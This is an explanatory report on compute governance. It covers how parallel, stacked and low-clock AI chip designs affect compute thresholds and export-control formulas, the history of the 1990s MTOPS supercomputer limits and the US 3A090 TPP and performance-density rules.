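# How parallel, low-clock AI hardware would affect compute-based oversight

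## How AI oversight counts computing power, and why chips do more work in parallel

Compute governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence through the hardware that runs it ("compute" means computing power). Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations, performed by thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town. A government that finds software hard to regulate, because anyone can copy it, can try to regulate the arithmetic, the chips or the buildings instead. This approach depends on measuring computing power sensibly, and chip designers keep changing where that power comes from. They add more units that work side by side, stack layers of silicon, and borrow ideas from the brain. Some of these designs also run at slower clock speeds than conventional chips.

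Governments use or are considering three tools. A compute threshold is an amount of computing above which a legal duty or restriction applies, such as a duty to report a training run. Chip tracking includes export controls on powerful chips and proposals to register each chip and follow it from owner to owner. Data-centre monitoring means finding the large sites where chips work together and observing their activity, using satellite images, power use or reports from the operators.

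### Why compute looks governable

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Their reasons are that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is concentrated.

How easily a data centre can be detected depends mostly on its size. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100s, AI chips that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. At 10.2 kilowatts for each eight-chip server, the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. Sites that large need permits and grid connections, and they are visible from above. An operator could still put one underground or inside another industrial plant, and an inspector who finds a data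 centre still has to learn which models run in it.

Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it. The owner can unplug it, and a cloud company can close a customer's account. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict once published because files can be copied at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

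Officials can quantify compute by counting chips and looking up their specifications, such as operations per second, memory size, memory bandwidth and the speed of the links between chips. There is no comparable measure of talent. A few companies also dominate the chip supply chain. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for chips at process nodes of 10 nanometres and below (a node is a generation of chip manufacturing, and smaller numbers mean denser transistors). TSMC's most advanced lines depend on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Nvidia designs more than 90% of data-centre GPUs, the graphics processing units that do most AI work.

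A shift in chip design mainly affects how well computing power can be quantified and how concentrated chip production is. A count of operations per second is useful only while it means roughly the same thing from one chip to the next. If a company can get good performance by stacking or multiplying dies from an older factory, the bottleneck at the newest factories matters less.

Sastry and colleagues expected compute governance to weaken over time. They argue that it works best when a given capability takes a lot of compute, when compute is expensive, and when using it takes a large data centre. Better algorithms cut the number of operations needed, better chips perform more operations per dollar, and training methods that tolerate slow links could let a developer spread one run over several smaller sites. Training to any fixed level of performance therefore becomes "somewhat less governable"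 each year. But they add that as long as scaling keeps improving models, the most capable ones will still take the most compute, so rules for frontier models should last longer than rules for a fixed capability.

### A total, a rate and a footprint

The three tools do not all measure the same thing, and the units are easy to mix up.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication. Training compute is the *total* number of operations used to train a model, regardless of how fast the hardware did them. FLOP/s, or operations per second, is a *rate* that describes hardware. Chip makers write a trillion operations per second as TFLOPS, which is easy to mistake for a total. The *footprint* is physical and is measured in chips, square millimetres of silicon, and watts. Training thresholds use the total, chip controls mostly use the rate, and a chip registry counts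 chips. Data-centre monitoring starts from the footprint and tries to estimate the rate and the total.

A simple formula connects them:

total = number of chips × peak rate per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak rate that a real workload achieves. An H100 peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At an illustrative utilisation of 40%, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. They would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the general reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order on AI (since revoked).

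Suppose the same chips ran at half the clock speed. Ten thousand of them would take 580 days, or 20,000 would take the original 290. **A lower clock speed does not by itself change the training total**, which is still 10²⁶ in both cases, so a reporting requirement at that threshold would still apply. But each chip would have half the rate, so it might fall below a limit on chip performance, and an inspector who counts chips could find twice as many.

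A chip's computing rate can also rise without the chip getting bigger. Nvidia's preliminary white paper on the H100 (2022) compares it with the previous generation, the A100. The die, the single piece of silicon that holds the chip's circuits, shrank slightly, from 826 to 814 square millimetres. Maximum rated power rose from 400 to 700 watts, and the peak 16-bit rate rose from 312 trillion operations per second to about 1,000 trillion. Counting chips or measuring silicon area would have missed this roughly threefold increase in rate. This is one reason the US export rule scores chips on total processing performance, which is based on the rate, and on performance density, which divides that score by die area.

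Sastry and colleagues also distinguish hardware capacity from the total computation used in training, and note that the two measures can support each other. An official who knows a cluster's specifications can work out whether it could have trained a given model.

### Inside an AI chip

A die carries billions of tiny electrical switches called transistors; the H100 has 80 billion. A clock signal coordinates them, and the circuits they form take one step at each tick. The clock speed is the number of ticks per second, measured in megahertz (millions) or gigahertz (billions).

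The arithmetic happens in cores, which Nvidia groups into blocks called streaming multiprocessors. Each block has its own small, fast memory, and the H100 has 132 blocks. An ordinary core does one multiplication and one addition per tick, but in 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, which do far more. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), a first-generation tensor core multiplied two 4×4 matrices, or grids of numbers, and added a third at every tick. This takes 64 multiply-adds, or 128 operations. Tensor cores suit AI because neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplication, and each entry in the resulting matrix can be computed independently of the others.

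Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the die in the same package. The H100's five stacks hold 80 gigabytes and deliver about 3 terabytes of data per second. Without that flow of data, the arithmetic units would be idle much of the time. Other links connect each chip to its neighbours so that thousands of chips can work on one model.

The peak rate of all this is just a product:

peak rate = number of units × operations per unit per cycle × clock speed

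Nvidia's 2017 V100 chip has a peak speed of 640 tensor cores × 128 operations per cycle × 1.53 billion cycles per second, or about 125 trillion operations per second. A designer can increase a chip's peak speed by raising any of these three factors. Typical speeds are lower. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that Nvidia calculates its peak figures from the "boost" clock, which a chip can hold only for a limited time before it gets too hot and slows down.

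### Why two slow units can beat one fast one

The choice between those three factors comes down largely to power. Each time a circuit switches, it charges or drains a small amount of electrical capacity, and doing so costs energy. Engineers call the resulting consumption dynamic power:

P = α × C × V² × f

Here α is activity (the fraction of the circuit that switches in a typical cycle), C is capacitance (how much charge the circuit moves per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock speed. Power is proportional to the clock speed and to the square of the voltage. A circuit with a slower clock can also run at a lower voltage, because it has more time for each step.

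Halving an arithmetic unit's clock and lowering its voltage from 1.0 to 0.8 cuts its power to 0.8² × 0.5 = 0.32 of the original, but also halves its throughput. Two of these slower units together match the original throughput while drawing 64% of the original power and taking up twice the area.

The power saving comes from lowering the voltage. Halving the clock at a constant voltage saves nothing, because the two units needed to do the same work each draw 50% of the original power. Dividing the power equation by f gives the dynamic energy per cycle, α × C × V², which does not depend on clock speed.

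For oversight, the awkward part is that this changes the footprint without changing the total. Ten thousand H100s at 700 watts draw 7 megawatts. If the same trade worked perfectly for whole chips, 20,000 half-speed versions would draw about 4.5 megawatts and finish the same training run on the same day. Someone who estimated the run from the electricity supply, using the old chips as a guide, would come out more than a third too low. (There are physical limits to how far such savings can go.)

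Real chips save less power than this, for several reasons. One is that transistors leak current even when they are not switching, and two units leak more than one. If leakage made up a fifth of the original unit's power and fell in proportion to voltage, the slow pair would draw 83% of the original power rather than 64%, cutting the saving by about half.

Silicon also costs money. Nvidia's largest dies are close to the maximum size that lithography equipment can print, and bigger dies have more defects. The full design behind the H100 includes 18,432 ordinary cores, but Del Sozzo and colleagues found no product with more than 16,896 of them switched on. Nvidia leaves some cores off partly so that it can sell dies with some faulty ones.

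The units also have to share data, and memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic performance. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that across Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025, peak 16-bit performance doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth doubled every 3.41 years. If memory bandwidth already limits a chip, adding arithmetic units speeds it up very little.

Finally, some work cannot be split between units. If a tenth of a job has to run in strict sequence, two half-speed units finish the other nine tenths as quickly as one full-speed unit would, but take twice as long over that tenth, so the whole job takes 10% longer. Even an unlimited number of full-speed units could make the job at most ten times faster, a result known as Amdahl's law. Matrix multiplication splits unusually well, which is why AI chips do so much more work in parallel than ordinary processors.

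### Why clocks stopped climbing

For decades, designers did not have to make this trade-off. Clock speeds grew by about 25% a year, from 740 kilohertz in the Intel 4004 to 3 gigahertz in Intel's 2008 Xeon server processors, according to *45-year CPU evolution* (2018). Between the Intel 386 of 1986 and the Pentium 4 of 2003, clock speed rose 200-fold and measured performance rose 1,000-fold, based on figures in *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022). If clock speeds had kept growing by 25% a year after 2008, processors would now run at around 165 gigahertz, far faster than any on sale.

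Dennard scaling made the long climb in clock speeds possible. When a transistor shrinks by a factor of 1.4 in each direction, its capacitance and voltage can both fall by that factor while its clock speed rises by the same factor. By the power equation, each transistor then draws half as much power. Twice as many fit in the same space, so each new generation ran faster without producing more heat per square millimetre.

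This broke down in the mid-2000s because the voltage could not keep falling. Transistors that switch at a lower voltage shut off less completely, so leakage rises steeply. If the voltage stays fixed while transistors shrink and clock speeds rise at the old rate, each transistor draws as much power as before, but twice as many fit in the same area, so heat per square millimetre doubles with each generation. Engineers call this the heat wall. Designers responded by holding clock speeds roughly steady and, as transistors kept shrinking, using the extra ones to add more cores.

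Clock speed was never a good measure of performance, because some chips do more work in each cycle than others. *45-year CPU evolution* gives the example of two 1990s processors, a 200-megahertz MIPS R10000 and a 400-megahertz Alpha 21164, that ran the same programs at about the same speed. IBM's Power2, at 135 megahertz, beat the same Alpha on floating-point work.

### Have AI chips actually slowed down?

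Nvidia's have not. The table compares two Intel processors with six generations of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. The GPU clocks are boost clocks from a comparison by the trade site Wccftech, *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast*, and the years are when each generation first appeared.

| Processor | Year | Clock speed | Ordinary (32-bit) cores | Tensor cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
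| Intel 4004 | 1971 | 0.74 MHz | – | – |
| Intel Xeon (45 nm) | 2008 | 3,000 MHz | – | – |
| Nvidia Kepler | 2012 | 875 MHz | 2,880 | none |
| Nvidia Maxwell | 2014 | 1,114 MHz | 3,072 | none |
| Nvidia Pascal | 2016 | 1,480 MHz | 3,584 | none |
| Nvidia Volta (V100) | 2017 | 1,530 MHz | 5,120 | 640 |
| Nvidia Ampere (A100) | 2020 | 1,410 MHz | 6,912 | 432 |
| Nvidia Hopper (H100) | 2022 | about 1,850 MHz | 16,896 | 528 |

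GPUs are "low-clock" compared with ordinary processors, running well below the 3 gigahertz of a 2008 server processor. The term is wrong for the trend, though, because GPU clock speeds roughly doubled from Kepler to Hopper, with one dip at the A100.

Parallelism grew much faster than clock speed, and in recent generations nearly all of that growth was inside each tensor core. From the V100 to the H100, the peak 16-bit rate rose eightfold, from 125 trillion to about 1,000 trillion operations per second. Clock speed contributed a factor of 1.2, and the number of tensor cores fell. Dividing the peak rate by the number of tensor cores and the clock speed gives the operations per tensor core per cycle, which rose from 128 in the V100 to 512 in the A100 and 1,024 in the H100. In its slides for the 2022 Hot Chips conference, Nvidia likewise advertised the H100's multiprocessors as having twice the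 performance per clock.

*Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019), however, concluded from data on more than 4,000 processors and GPUs that rising clock frequency had been the most important factor in GPU improvement. That fits the early rows of the table, where clock frequency rose 69% between Kepler and Pascal while the core count rose only 24%. But the study came out just two years after the first tensor cores, and the sources of GPU improvement since then look quite different.

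*Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) covers more than a hundred AI processors, including many that are not GPUs. It plots each one's peak operations per second against its peak power, the two numbers buyers care about. An outsider can learn little from a chip's clock speed without also knowing how many arithmetic units it has and how many operations each unit performs per cycle.

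### Stacking and brain-inspired design

3D stacking places dies on top of one another and wires them together vertically. Most AI chips today have their memory stacks beside the processor. Moving them on top shortens the wires and fits more computing into each package, but it also traps heat. *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (Silicon Semiconductor, 2025) describes how Imec, a Belgian chip research institute, simulated a GPU with four memory stacks directly above it. With no countermeasures the GPU reached 141.7°C, against 69.1°C for the side-by-side layout. Imec brought this down to 70.8°C by changing the memory stacks, cooling from both sides and slowing the clock. Halving the GPU's clock took the peak temperature from 120°C to below 100°C and slowed training steps by only 28%, presumably because the GPU had been spending part of its time waiting for memory.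 The stacked package still had higher throughput for its size than the side-by-side one. Although this was a simulation and not a product, it suggests a realistic route to lower-clock AI chips, since designers who stack silicon may find it worth giving up some clock speed to reduce heat.

The layout of neuromorphic chips is based on the brain. They place memory beside many small computing units, and often a unit is active only when a signal reaches it, so α in the power equation is very low. A well-known example is IBM's TrueNorth, which came out of a US defence research programme about a decade ago. Reuther and colleagues trace IBM's later NorthPole chip back to that work. NorthPole has 256 cores and does digital arithmetic on 8-, 4- and 2-bit numbers, which are much less precise than the 16-bit numbers used for the peak rates above. It is built for inference, which means running models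 that are already trained. Sastry and colleagues thought in 2024 that neuromorphic chips in general were useful mainly for inference, and that they would probably still need the existing silicon supply chain in the short term. If that is right, such chips are a bigger problem for rules that count operations than for rules that track chips after they leave the factory.

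## The supercomputer export limits that parallel machines overtook

From 1991 to 2006, the US government gave computers a performance score and required exporters to get a licence before selling those above a set limit to countries it distrusted. It raised the limit almost a thousandfold in ten years, then had to abandon the scoring formula, partly because of parallel machines.

The controls were meant for supercomputers, which can help a military simulate nuclear explosions or design aircraft. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, explain that the controls were simple to apply at first because the world had only a few supercomputers and US firms made almost all of them. In 1984 the US and Japan, the other main producer, agreed to coordinate their sales.

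### What an MTOPS score counted

Officials called the score Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP) and expressed it in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Like an AI chip's peak rate, it was calculated from the machine's design, not measured in a test. *Back to Bits* (Hawkins and Vuduc, 2025) notes that CTP also adjusted for the bit length of the numbers.

A single computer's score was close to the sum of its processors' scores. *Export Controls* (2000), a review by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), mentions a new chip rated at 6,100 MTOPS. A computer with four of them would score about 24,000, or 3.9 times as much. McLoughlin and Fergusson give a larger example, in which one of Intel's Itanium chips scored 6,500 and a server with 32 of them scored 190,000, or 29 times as much.

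The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, described past practice under CTP in *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006). Officials did not add up the performance of computers that communicated over common networks such as Ethernet, so a room full of them counted as one computer.

GAO complained that MTOPS depended heavily, "if not exclusively", on clock speed. That seems too strong, since four chips scored nearly four times as much as one at the same clock speed. GAO had a stronger case when it criticized the score for leaving out factors such as the time needed to fetch data from memory and the connections between processors. A 1997 meeting of officials, industry representatives and academics had found that real performance could differ from the calculated score by a factor of two.

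### From 195 to 190,000

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to Western Europe and Japan, in tier 1, needed no licence, while tier 4, which included Iran and Iraq, could buy almost nothing. Most of the argument was about tier 3, which included China, Russia and India. The table shows the score above which an export needed a licence and the date the government announced each limit. From 1996 onwards, the limits are those for tier 3.

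| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

On average, the limit doubled about once a year. Parallelism explains only part of that. A single Itanium scored 33 times the 1992 limit, and putting 32 of them in one server added another factor of 29. Faster individual chips, at a time when clock speeds were still climbing, therefore contributed about as much as putting more chips in each machine.

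The faster chips were also ordinary products. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, at least twice the 1994 limit for a whole supercomputer. By 2004 most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000, so a government that had kept the old limits would have had to license exports of office PCs.

In 1991, the year CTP came into use, an appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and proposed indexing the limit instead. The appendix was not written on behalf of the main panel.

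### Clusters of ordinary computers

Raising the limit dealt with faster chips but not with clusters. A Cray-2 supercomputer cost $12 million to $17 million in 1985, according to *Linux and High-Performance Computing* (Bader, 2026), and in the 1990s researchers began building their own machines out of networked servers. By May 1999, an advisory committee to the Commerce Department knew that some clusters made from parts anyone could buy reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the White House set more than a year later.

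The 70,000 figure needs some caution. GAO warned that multiplying one computer's score by the number of computers is inaccurate because it ignores the time spent handing out tasks and exchanging results. Lawrence Livermore, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, estimated that clusters performed at best about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines. But clusters were cheap, since linking the computers added only 10 to 30% to their cost and much of the software was free.

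Clusters were harder to run than to build. Staff at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, pointed out that without a vendor's software, people had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data by hand. Livermore staff thought this would be less of an obstacle in India and China, where skilled labour was cheap. GAO's review includes a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country.

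A limit on single machines could still work for some applications, namely problems that did not split well enough to run on a cluster and battlefield uses that needed answers faster than a cluster could give them. The White House acknowledged that such applications existed but did not identify them.

### The argument over raising the limits

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart made the main case for the 1996 increase in *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense departments commissioned. They judged whether a government could still control a computer by its power and size, how easily its owner could upgrade it, how many units the maker sold, whether the maker sold them through dealers, and how much the cheapest version cost. They concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control and that those up to 7,000 MTOPS would be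 by 1997. The administration then set its civilian limit for tier 3 at 7,000 MTOPS.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticised the evidence for this. The Stanford authors had given no data to show that the machines were uncontrollable, and their estimate of how many units were too many to track ran from 200 to several thousand. They also had not assessed what countries such as China could do with the computers, although the government had asked them to. (Goodman said the government did not collect the necessary data.)

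GAO came to a different view after examining who sold these machines. US companies and their subsidiaries dominated the market, their only global competitors were three Japanese firms, and Japan had similar export controls. India's and Russia's own machines reached about 2,000 MTOPS, and China's about 2,500. GAO therefore thought that tier 3 countries could not easily get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. The Commerce Department replied that counting foreign suppliers was a Cold War habit that made little sense when markets were so porous.

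The Stanford paper and the Commerce Department turned out to be right about the trend, though their evidence was thin. Within two years of GAO's review, a single mass-market chip scored more than 2,000. Buyers did get around the controls, and GAO mentions 17 computers that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. But it found no evidence that countries of concern had secretly upgraded American machines past the limit.

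Goodman and Wolcott returned to the subject with Patrick Homer in CISAC's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They set three conditions for an effective control: an important military problem requires a powerful computer, a country of concern is able to work on that problem, and the computer has features that make it controllable. They judged that export controls could still work but were much weaker than before, because few applications clearly met all three conditions.

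By 2000 GAO was calling the whole system ineffective, mainly because of clusters, but it still objected to how the White House justified each increase. Officials had set the 28,000 limit just above the 26,000 that a new eight-processor machine would score, and industry expected that machine to sell widely within months. The law required officials to consider every significant military use up to the new limit, but they had discussed only 22 of the 172.

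IT World Canada reported that GAO also found the increase to 190,000 was not adequately justified. The increase was meant to let companies sell 32-chip Itanium servers, but only one of the ten companies GAO surveyed had such a server.

GAO also collected twelve alternatives, and several of them would look familiar to anyone working on AI chips now:

- **Counting processors** was simple, but experts could not agree on what a processor was.
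- **Measuring power** failed because two equally fast systems could get different ratios, depending on their boxes and power supplies.
- **Running a standard benchmark** invited designers to game it, and the result changed with the operating system.
- **Controlling network equipment** came too late, because factories around the world already made it.
- **Tagging machines and monitoring them remotely** needed the buyer's cooperation, and a buyer left alone with the tag could tamper with it.

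Others suggested tying the limit to the list of the world's 500 fastest computers, so that it would rise automatically. GAO did not test whether any of these ideas would work.

### The 2006 replacement

In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, agreed on a new measure. The US adopted it the following April through Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). By then CTP was hard to calculate, sometimes required confidential design details, and overrated machines built from ordinary processors compared with true vector supercomputers. (A vector processor applies one instruction to a long row of numbers.)

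The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), starts with each processor's peak rate, R:

R = 64-bit floating-point operations per cycle × clock speed

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

The weight W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The 0.9 reflects the share of peak speed that vector machines achieved on the applications officials cared about. The unit is the weighted teraflop, which is a trillion weighted operations per second.

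IBM's BlueGene/L is a supercomputer with thousands of slow processors. Each one runs at 0.7 gigahertz and does four operations per cycle, so R is 2.8 billion operations per second, or 0.0028 teraflops. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.00084, and 4,096 of them score 3.44. The next table, based on the Bureau of Industry and Security's worked examples, compares this score with those of two machines that use AMD's Opteron processors.

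| 4,096 processors arranged as | Clock speed | Operations per cycle | APP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM BlueGene/L | 0.7 GHz | 4 | 3.44 |
| Cray XT3 | 2.6 GHz | 2 | 6.39 |
| Four-processor servers on Ethernet | 2.6 GHz | 2 | 0.006 |

This formula works for chips with slow clocks. One of the guide's other examples is a reconfigurable processor that runs at 150 megahertz and does 100 operations per cycle. Its peak rate is two and a half times that of the 3-gigahertz Intel chip listed beside it.

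The bottom two rows are more troubling. Their processors are equally fast, but one machine scores 1,024 times as much as the other because processors linked by Cray's special network count as a single computer, while those linked by Ethernet do not. The exemption also covered InfiniBand, a fast network now common in AI data centres. So APP never solved the cluster problem. Officials narrowed the controls to purpose-built supercomputers and stopped controlling clusters.

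APP also ignores arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits. That made sense for scientific simulation, but AI mostly uses shorter numbers. IBM's NorthPole, the brain-inspired chip that works with 8 bits or fewer, would score zero. The newer US formula for AI chips takes bit length into account again, but AMD (2026) still publishes APP values for its server processors.

### How far the comparison holds today

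A few companies dominate the AI chip supply chain today, whereas computer companies in 2000 expected to produce tens of thousands of the relevant chips and systems per month, for anyone who wanted one. This should make AI chips easier to control, but having few makers is not enough. US firms also dominated the supercomputer market in 1998, and the limits failed because the technology spread through mass-market products and resellers. AI chips are easier to control only as long as their makers know who the final buyers are and ordinary products stay well behind in performance.

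If scores simply added up, about 20 of the fastest mass-market chips of August 2000 would have reached 70,000 MTOPS, and they would have fitted in an ordinary room. A frontier AI cluster, by contrast, fills a large data centre. Buyers can still combine weaker AI chips to make up for the ones they cannot get, but they need so many that the site is hard to hide.

The military uses of the 1990s also tended to need a fixed amount of computing. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter with a Cray that scored 958 MTOPS, and the Department of Energy thought personal computers were adequate for designing a simple nuclear weapon. Once cheap machines passed those levels, raising the export limit could not keep those uses out of reach. Frontier AI is different as long as more computing keeps producing better models, but any fixed AI capability is likely to come within reach of cheap machines in the same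 way.

Two lessons carry over to AI chips. A fixed limit needs regular revision, preferably based on what a given amount of computing makes possible and not just on what companies are about to sell. A limit on each device also does not limit the total computing power someone can assemble, so regulators have to decide when linked devices count as one system.

The 1990s inspections are a warning for chip tracking in particular. US officials who visited exported computers could confirm that a machine was still where it was supposed to be. But Energy Department laboratory staff told GAO that an owner could easily hide what the machine was doing, and that the inspectors had no computer training that would help them find out.

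## The US export rule for AI chips and its performance formulas

In October 2022, sixteen years after dropping its MTOPS score for supercomputers, the US government began scoring hardware for export again, this time by individual chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security added an entry called 3A090 to its list of controlled goods, and anyone sending a chip that meets the entry's criteria to China or a number of other countries needs a licence. Officials have since rewritten the criteria and added related rules, partly because Nvidia kept designing products that fell just outside the criteria.

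### The interconnect test of 2022

The first version of 3A090 covered a chip only if it met thresholds for both processing power and connection speed. Its peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to be at least 4,800, and its links to chips other than memory had to carry at least 600 gigabytes per second. Chips that train a model together need fast links because they constantly exchange results, while a gaming card mostly works alone.

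Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and links of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic rate but slower links of 400 gigabytes per second. It also slowed the links on the H100 to make the H800, which stayed outside the rule despite scoring more than three times the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, so the slower links did not prevent large training runs.

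Officials dropped the interconnect test in October 2023. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), they replaced the old paragraph a, including four sub-paragraphs, with simpler paragraphs a and b, which rely on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density.

### Scoring an H100

The formula for TPP appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

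TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulates (the multiply-adds that tensor cores perform) per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies by 2 because datasheets count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. The bit length is that of the longer input to the multiplication. If a chip has several processing units, its score is the sum of theirs.

The H100 that Nvidia sells peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers (the preliminary white paper rounded this to 1,000). That is 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates, so:

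TPP = 2 × 494.5 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but each operation counts for half as much, so the score is the same. When a chip's scores differ between bit lengths, the rule uses the highest. Nvidia also advertises twice the speed for "sparse" matrices, in which half the entries are zeros that the chip can skip, but the rule uses the speed for dense matrices.

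Clock speed affects TPP only through the peak rate. Unusual designs are not automatically exempt, since the entry lists in-memory and neural processors as well as GPUs.

The peak rate is a theoretical maximum, which officials take to be the highest figure in the manufacturer's documents. If a manufacturer advertises a modest clock speed to limit heat, a buyer with better cooling might be able to run the chip faster than the speed used to calculate its TPP. Lowering the clock can also reduce TPP more than it reduces useful performance. For example, halving the clock in Imec's simulation would have halved the GPU's TPP, but training slowed by much less.

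### The same throughput on more silicon

With a limit on TPP alone, a manufacturer could sell the same computing power in smaller pieces. Four chips that each did a quarter of an H100's work would score just under 4,000, below the main threshold of 4,800. The rule therefore also uses performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

An H100 has a density of 15,800 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. Each quarter-size chip would have the same density, because its score and area would both be a quarter of the H100's.

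The table shows how the two measures combine for chips designed or marketed for data centres. The cut-offs come from the February 2025 text, and the official summary of the latest rule, from November 2026, lists no change to them.

| TPP | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to 3.2 | 3.2 to 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | – | – | – | – |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | – | – | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
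| 2,400 to 4,800 | – | 3A090.b | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 4,800 or more | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |

Paragraph a is the stricter tier. Exporters can ship data-centre chips in paragraph b without an individual licence if they meet the conditions of a licence exception.

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 that just met the density threshold of 5.92 would have an area of about 811 square millimetres, almost exactly that of an H100. The density test therefore extends the main threshold to smaller chips. A smaller chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls under paragraph a if a die of that size, built the same way, would score 4,800.

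If the designer of a 600-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 4,000 halves its clock speed, they can either double the number of arithmetic units to make up for the lost speed or accept the loss.

| Version | Area | TPP | Density | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 600 mm² | 4,000 | 6.7 | 3A090.a |
| Half the clock, twice the units | 1,200 mm² | 4,000 | 3.3 | 3A090.b |
| Half the clock, same units | 600 mm² | 2,000 | 3.3 | 3A090.b |

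**The chip with twice the units does as much arithmetic as the original, but it falls in the lighter tier.** It might even be the better product. If its voltage could fall along with its clock, as in the earlier example of two slow units, it would need about a third less power for the same work. (It would also have to be two dies in one package, since 1,200 square millimetres is more than lithography equipment can print as one.)

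Escaping the rule by adding chip area takes a lot of silicon. To get below both tiers, a chip with a TPP of 4,000 would need more than 2,500 square millimetres, or just over three H100 dies, for a quarter of an H100's arithmetic. That is about 12 times as much silicon per unit of TPP. A company can therefore still sell computing power that escapes the rule, but only by using far more factory capacity, which is less of a deterrent if the factory is old and its capacity is cheap. At a TPP of 4,800 or more, extra area makes no difference, so an H100 rebuilt at half the clock on twice the silicon would still be in paragraph a.

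### Stacked dies and older transistors

Applicable die area is the combined area of all the logic dies made with a process that uses non-planar transistors, not the area the chip takes up on a circuit board. In a non-planar transistor, the gate that switches the current wraps around a raised channel instead of lying flat on top of it, as in a planar transistor, and so controls the channel better. Most chip factories adopted one such design, the FinFET, at around the 16- and 14-nanometre nodes.

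If one 600-square-millimetre logic die is stacked on another, the package has a footprint of 600 square millimetres, but its applicable area is 1,200 if both dies have non-planar transistors. The stacked chip therefore gets the same density score as one with the same dies side by side. Counting both dies is a sensible way to measure how much advanced silicon a chip uses, but it doesn't show how much computing fits into a given space.

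Memory dies do not count, so stacking memory on a processor leaves its density unchanged. The definition is unclear on whether a die that holds mostly cache (the small, fast memory close to the arithmetic units) counts as logic.

Planar dies add nothing to the applicable area, but any processing units on them still add to TPP. If a company put a planar die with some arithmetic units under a modern one, the chip's density score would rise. Companies therefore can't dilute the score with cheap old silicon. A chip made only of planar dies has an applicable area of zero, so its density score is undefined, but the TPP threshold of 4,800 still applies to it, however old the process.

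These details matter only to a limited extent for stacked Chinese designs on older processes, such as Huawei's LogicFolding and the DF1000. An export rule can stop a foreign factory from supplying a Chinese company, but it has much less effect on a chip that Chinese companies design, manufacture and use in China.

### What an arithmetic limit misses

TPP and performance density measure arithmetic, but a chip that runs a language model must also move a lot of data. During *prefill*, the model processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. During *decoding*, it writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The chip must read the model's parameters from memory again for each token, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time.

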